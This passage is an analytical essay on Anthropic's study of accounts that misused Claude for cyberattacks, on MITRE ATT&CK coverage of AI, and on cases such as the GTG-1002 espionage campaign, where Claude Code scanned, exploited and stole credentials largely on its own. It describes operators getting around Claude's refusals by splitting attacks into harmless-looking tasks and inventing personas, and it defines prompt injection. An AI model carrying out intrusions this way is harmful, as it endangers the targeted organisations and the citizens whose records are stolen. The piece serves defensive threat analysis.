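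However, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The hypothetical malware author, who has harmed nobody yet, scores higher than the average account that used Claude to move through a network. That is acceptable for a list of accounts to investigate, but a high average score doesn't mean that a high share of attacks succeeded.

### What attackers used Claude for

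Most accounts used Claude to prepare an attack or to hide one:

| Use | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique under Defense Evasion, a tactic MITRE has since split | 84.4% |
| Developing malware (T1587.001) | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into a legitimate program (T1055) | 30.3% |
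| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The last figure represents 54 accounts. Many attackers never get far enough to need lateral movement, some may use other tools for it, and Claude may refuse to help, so the figure doesn't show that Claude was bad at it. How often a technique appears in a table of misuse depends on all of these factors as well as on the model's ability.

These 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. They also found five techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts, including stealing passwords from the operating system and planting a web shell (a page on a compromised web server that lets the attacker run commands). Another of the five is Remote Services, but fewer than 12 accounts used Claude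 for it, so its ratio is based on few cases.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to their risk score. The correlation between the two was 0.27, which means the number of techniques accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

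This is useful evidence against relying on technique counts, since it comes from hundreds of real accounts, but the selection of accounts may exaggerate the result. If the study had included thousands of people who asked one harmless-looking question and left, their accounts would have had few techniques and low scores, and the correlation would probably have been higher.

Guru and colleagues also found no statistical difference in risk between people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only the coding tools. This is a little surprising, because the choice of interface contributes to the score. But 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so at most about 166 did not, and the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

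### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort.

The techniques changed much less. The median account used 16 in both halves of the year. Account Discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and Automated Exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. If these are relative changes, 100 cases of Account Discovery in the first half would have become about 109 in the second. Either the list of techniques does not capture most of what made the later accounts riskier, or something other than the attackers' behaviour raised the scores.

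Better detection could do that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 low-risk and 500 riskier attackers use Claude in both halves of the year.

| Half of the year | Low-risk attackers caught | Riskier attackers caught | Riskier share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of 500 = 100 | 10% of 500 = 50 | 33% |
| Second | 20% of 500 = 100 | 25% of 500 = 125 | 56% |

The whole rise could come from Anthropic catching more of the riskier attackers. Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed, but they also point to the growing number of attackers who ask for help inside a network. A company that gets better at detecting dangerous activity will also find more of those requests, so their growth doesn't rule out improved detection as the full explanation.

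The score could also rise without any change in what attackers ask for. The vulnerability component depends partly on what the model can do, so the same request may score higher after a new model comes out. The increase in risk would be real, but it would come from the new model rather than from attackers choosing riskier activities.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that attackers have been moving in this direction. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to run intrusions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that by November 2026 it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These reports make a real increase in AI-run attacks more plausible, but they can't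 confirm the jump from 33% to 56% among one company's banned accounts.

### GTG-1002, the account with the highest score

Anthropic's main evidence that technique lists miss something important is a single espionage campaign, which it disclosed in November 2025 and attributes to a group it calls GTG-1002. According to MITRE, the group is probably linked to China, and the campaign took place in September 2025 and had about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

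The attackers ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. They connected it to ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of letting a model use other software. The model could then run the tools itself and decide what to try next based on the results. In the intrusion that Guru and colleagues describe in most detail, the work went roughly as follows:

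| Part of the operation | What happened | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The operators set the direction of the campaign | People |
| Reconnaissance | Claude scanned and mapped dozens of services that faced the internet | Claude |
| Entry | Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud systems | Claude |
| Credential theft and lateral movement | Claude collected login keys and access tokens, then used them to reach other systems | Claude |
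| Collection | Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records | Claude |
| Removal of the data | The attackers downloaded the records to their own machine | People |

VentureBeat reports that Claude Code carried out 80 to 90% of tactical operations autonomously. This figure doesn't measure its share of the important decisions. If an operator gives 3 instructions and an agent runs 97 commands, the operator has done 3% of the work by this kind of count, even though those instructions may have determined which network to attack and which data to take.

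GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, almost twice the median number of techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues infer that orchestration distinguished GTG-1002 from these accounts. The attackers had built scaffolding that let the model link many stages of an attack into one operation, and ATT&CK has no identifier for this kind of orchestration.

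### Does the case support the inference?

The claim that a count of techniques could not have identified GTG-1002 seems right. If low-risk accounts also use more than 30 techniques, a count of 30 can't be the reason for a score of 100.

The claim that orchestration explains the score is much weaker. A score of 100 means full points for threat, vulnerability and impact. A state-linked group with clear intentions and skilled operators would score highly for threat, and confirmed break-ins at government bodies would bring many of the points for impact. Orchestration is not a component of ARiES. It can affect the vulnerability component, but so does the use of Claude Code, which four fifths of the accounts used. A group with the same intentions and victims might have scored nearly as much while asking Claude for help one step at a time.

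The data on the other 831 accounts can't be used to test the inference either, because the researchers recorded ATT&CK techniques and had no category for orchestration. All 13,873 observations fit into ATT&CK because the team extracted only the kinds of thing ATT&CK describes. To test the inference, they would need to return to the logs, grade each account by how autonomously the model acted, and compare accounts with similar intentions, victims and techniques. Anthropic is developing ways to detect autonomous execution over many steps, which might eventually make this possible.

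Neither the risk score nor the list of techniques shows how much of the orchestration the model did, either. According to MITRE, the operators broke the attacks into separate tasks and invented personas so that Claude would not recognise what it was helping with. Breaking an attack into tasks is part of orchestration, and the operators, their scaffolding and the model seem to have shared that work.

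The data also come from only one company. Attackers can combine Claude with another company's model, or with an open-weight model that runs on their own machines, and Anthropic sees only what they do with Claude. An account that seems to have used AI only to write malware may belong to someone who used a different model inside the victim's network. One person may also have several accounts, so there may be fewer attackers than the 832 accounts suggest.

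There is still a good practical reason to think orchestration mattered. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and an agent that works through internal systems without waiting for instructions lets the same staff attack more organisations. This argument is about speed and scale, though, and Guru and colleagues don't compare GTG-1002's speed with that of a similar group working by hand.

### The same campaign in MITRE's catalogue

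MITRE has its own entry for GTG-1002, under the name "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". Before version 20, the entry listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques, compared with Anthropic's 30. The two lists also differ in content.

MITRE's general description of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but none of the 26 entries in its list belongs to that tactic. Guru and colleagues list two techniques that do, Remote Services: SSH and Exploitation of Remote Services. Some disagreement is natural, since MITRE generally works from public reports, while Anthropic had the attackers' sessions. But an analyst who looked only at MITRE's list would miss the tactic that Anthropic found to be the strongest marker of risk.

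MITRE's entry mentions autonomy in its explanatory text. Under Automated Collection (T1119), for instance, MITRE writes that Claude Code gathered and processed large volumes of data without human direction. But the same identifier applies to an ordinary script that copies every spreadsheet it finds, so a count of identifiers doesn't show that an AI agent was involved.

### What ATT&CK now records about AI

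The usual defence of ATT&CK is that it focuses on behaviour instead of tools. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. In the invoice intrusion, a login with the accountant's password looks the same on the file server whether a person or an agent typed it, and the company can respond the same way, by changing the password and requiring a second proof of identity.

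This is a good argument for keeping "phishing with AI" out of the catalogue as a separate technique. But MITRE has not applied the principle strictly, since several entries now mention AI by name. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, says version 20 added two under Execution. Both concern prompt injection, which means giving a language model malicious instructions that it then follows.

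| Entry | Tactic | What the attacker does | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), new in version 20 | Execution | Gives a model the malicious instructions directly | Usually the target |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), new in version 20 | Execution | Hides the instructions in material that the model reads as part of its normal work | Target |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Reconnaissance | Asks a model to find and analyse public information about a victim | Tool |
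| Generate Content (T1683) | Resource Development | Prepares text, images, audio or video for an attack, with or without AI | Possible tool |
| Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Resource Development | Gets access to an AI tool | Tool |

The table's explanations of prompt injection follow MITRE's definition in ATLAS. An analyst could now use Indirect Prompt Injection to label an attack that hides instructions for a company's AI assistant in an invoice. The direct form is less clear-cut because in ATLAS it can include getting a model to produce harmful content. It might therefore also describe how GTG-1002's operators persuaded Claude to cooperate, which would make Claude both the target of the injection and the tool for the attack.

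Rees also lists Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), a new entry under Stealth. Judging by its name, it covers ways to get around controls that block automated visitors. Both AI agents and simple scripts may need to do this, so the entry would not show that AI was involved.

The entries for AI as a tool are narrow. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* links the technique to choosing targets, researching their staff and technology, and finding contact details for phishing, but doesn't cover an agent that reads the results and starts the attack. MITRE's *Generate Content* excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities. The entry for obtaining AI comes closest to describing automation. According to Glexia's copy of that entry, an attacker who uses a public language model is in effect outsourcing or automating certain tasks. But the same identifier would apply to GTG-1002 and to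 an attacker who asked a chatbot to correct one email.

MITRE's ATLAS goes a little further with its entry *Generate Malicious Commands*, which describes attackers who use a language model to write commands during an attack and gives the LameHug malware as an example. The model takes part in the live operation, but it doesn't orchestrate it, because somebody else has chosen the task.

These entries record that an attacker obtained an AI tool, used it for a particular job, or attacked someone else's AI system, but none of them records orchestration.

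### The breach of Mexican government systems

MITRE also added a campaign entry in version 20 for what its release notes call "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". This appears to be the campaign that Dragos examined for its effects on a water utility. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) summarises an investigation by Gambit Security, which uncovered the breach. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker compromised at least nine public bodies, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records.

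According to TechRadar, the attacker worked alone and used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 for both planning and execution, and AI generated and executed about 75% of the remote commands. This figure can't be compared directly with the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, which is a share of "tactical operations" rather than commands. Neither figure shows who made the important decisions.

The case shows better than GTG-1002 how AI can change an attacker's apparent strength. On RAND's scale, one person working for several weeks is at OC2, the level of a professional but opportunistic attack. Breaking into nine government bodies and hundreds of systems in about seven weeks looks more like the work of a team. This is only an impression, because the outcome also depends on how well those systems were protected, and a skilled person can do great damage to a badly defended network without AI.

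The breach also shows why one provider's records are incomplete. Anthropic could see the attacker's requests to Claude Code and OpenAI could see those to GPT-4.1, so a risk score based on either company's records alone would cover only part of the operation.

A campaign entry is a sensible place to record such a case because MITRE can describe how a person and the AI tools worked together. But it doesn't solve the problem of comparing cases. MITRE calls one of these campaigns "AI-orchestrated" and the other "AI-assisted". These labels come from a name and a release note, and no published scale defines them, so an analyst can't use them to find every campaign in which a model chose its own next step.

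### Does autonomy belong in a list of techniques?

Anthropic wants MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" for autonomous and decision-making behaviour, and the two organisations are discussing how ATT&CK could change. The case for a category of some kind is strong. Without a shared term for orchestration, investigators will describe it differently or leave it out, and nobody will be able to count it. Howard and Longstaff made a similar complaint in 1998. Irregular also reversed its decision to leave planning out of its list of capabilities.

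But autonomy is not a technique in ATT&CK's sense. It concerns who decides to steal a password and what to do next, and it can accompany any technique under any tactic. Three versions of the invoice intrusion show what the current identifiers leave out:

| Version | Who chooses the next step | Who runs the commands | ATT&CK entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker works alone | The attacker | The attacker | The original list |
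| The attacker asks a chatbot for each command | The attacker | The attacker | The original list plus T1588.007 |
| The attacker gives an agent the goal and waits | The agent | The agent | The original list plus T1588.007 |

An analyst would record the second and third versions identically, although the third needs far less from the attacker. Adding a technique called "autonomous orchestration" would distinguish them, but the analyst could only mark it as present or absent. GTG-1002 would be awkward to classify this way, because people set its direction and controlled the final exfiltration of data while the model did most of the work in between.

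Supporters of a new technique for orchestration can cite Automated Collection and Automated Exfiltration, which are already defined partly by the absence of a person. But each of these serves one goal, either gathering data or removing it. Orchestration runs through the whole attack, so it would have to appear in every column of the matrix or in none.

Labeling each procedure would work better than adding another technique. The label could state who chose the step, who carried it out and whether a person had to approve it. For GTG-1002, the label on internal discovery would record that the model chose and carried out the step, and the label on data exfiltration would record that a person directed it. The order of the steps could be recorded separately, in a format such as Attack Flow, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense already maintains and which links the evidence from an incident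 into sequences. A sequence doesn't show who planned it, so it would need the labels too.

Victims often can't fill in these labels because, as MITRE warns in *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026), much of this activity takes place where the target can't see it. ATT&CK already has a tactic, Resource Development, for preparations that victims rarely observe, so this is not a decisive objection to the labels, but most incident reports would have blank or guessed labels. Defenders can look for indirect signs, such as the bursts of high-volume activity that CISA associates with agentic frameworks, but a fast conventional script also produces bursts.

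AI companies and evaluators are much better placed to check whether a person told the model to search the accountant's computer for a route to the file server or the model did so unprompted, because they often have the prompts, the model's commands and the results. They could add these labels to their own test results without waiting for MITRE to change the catalogue.
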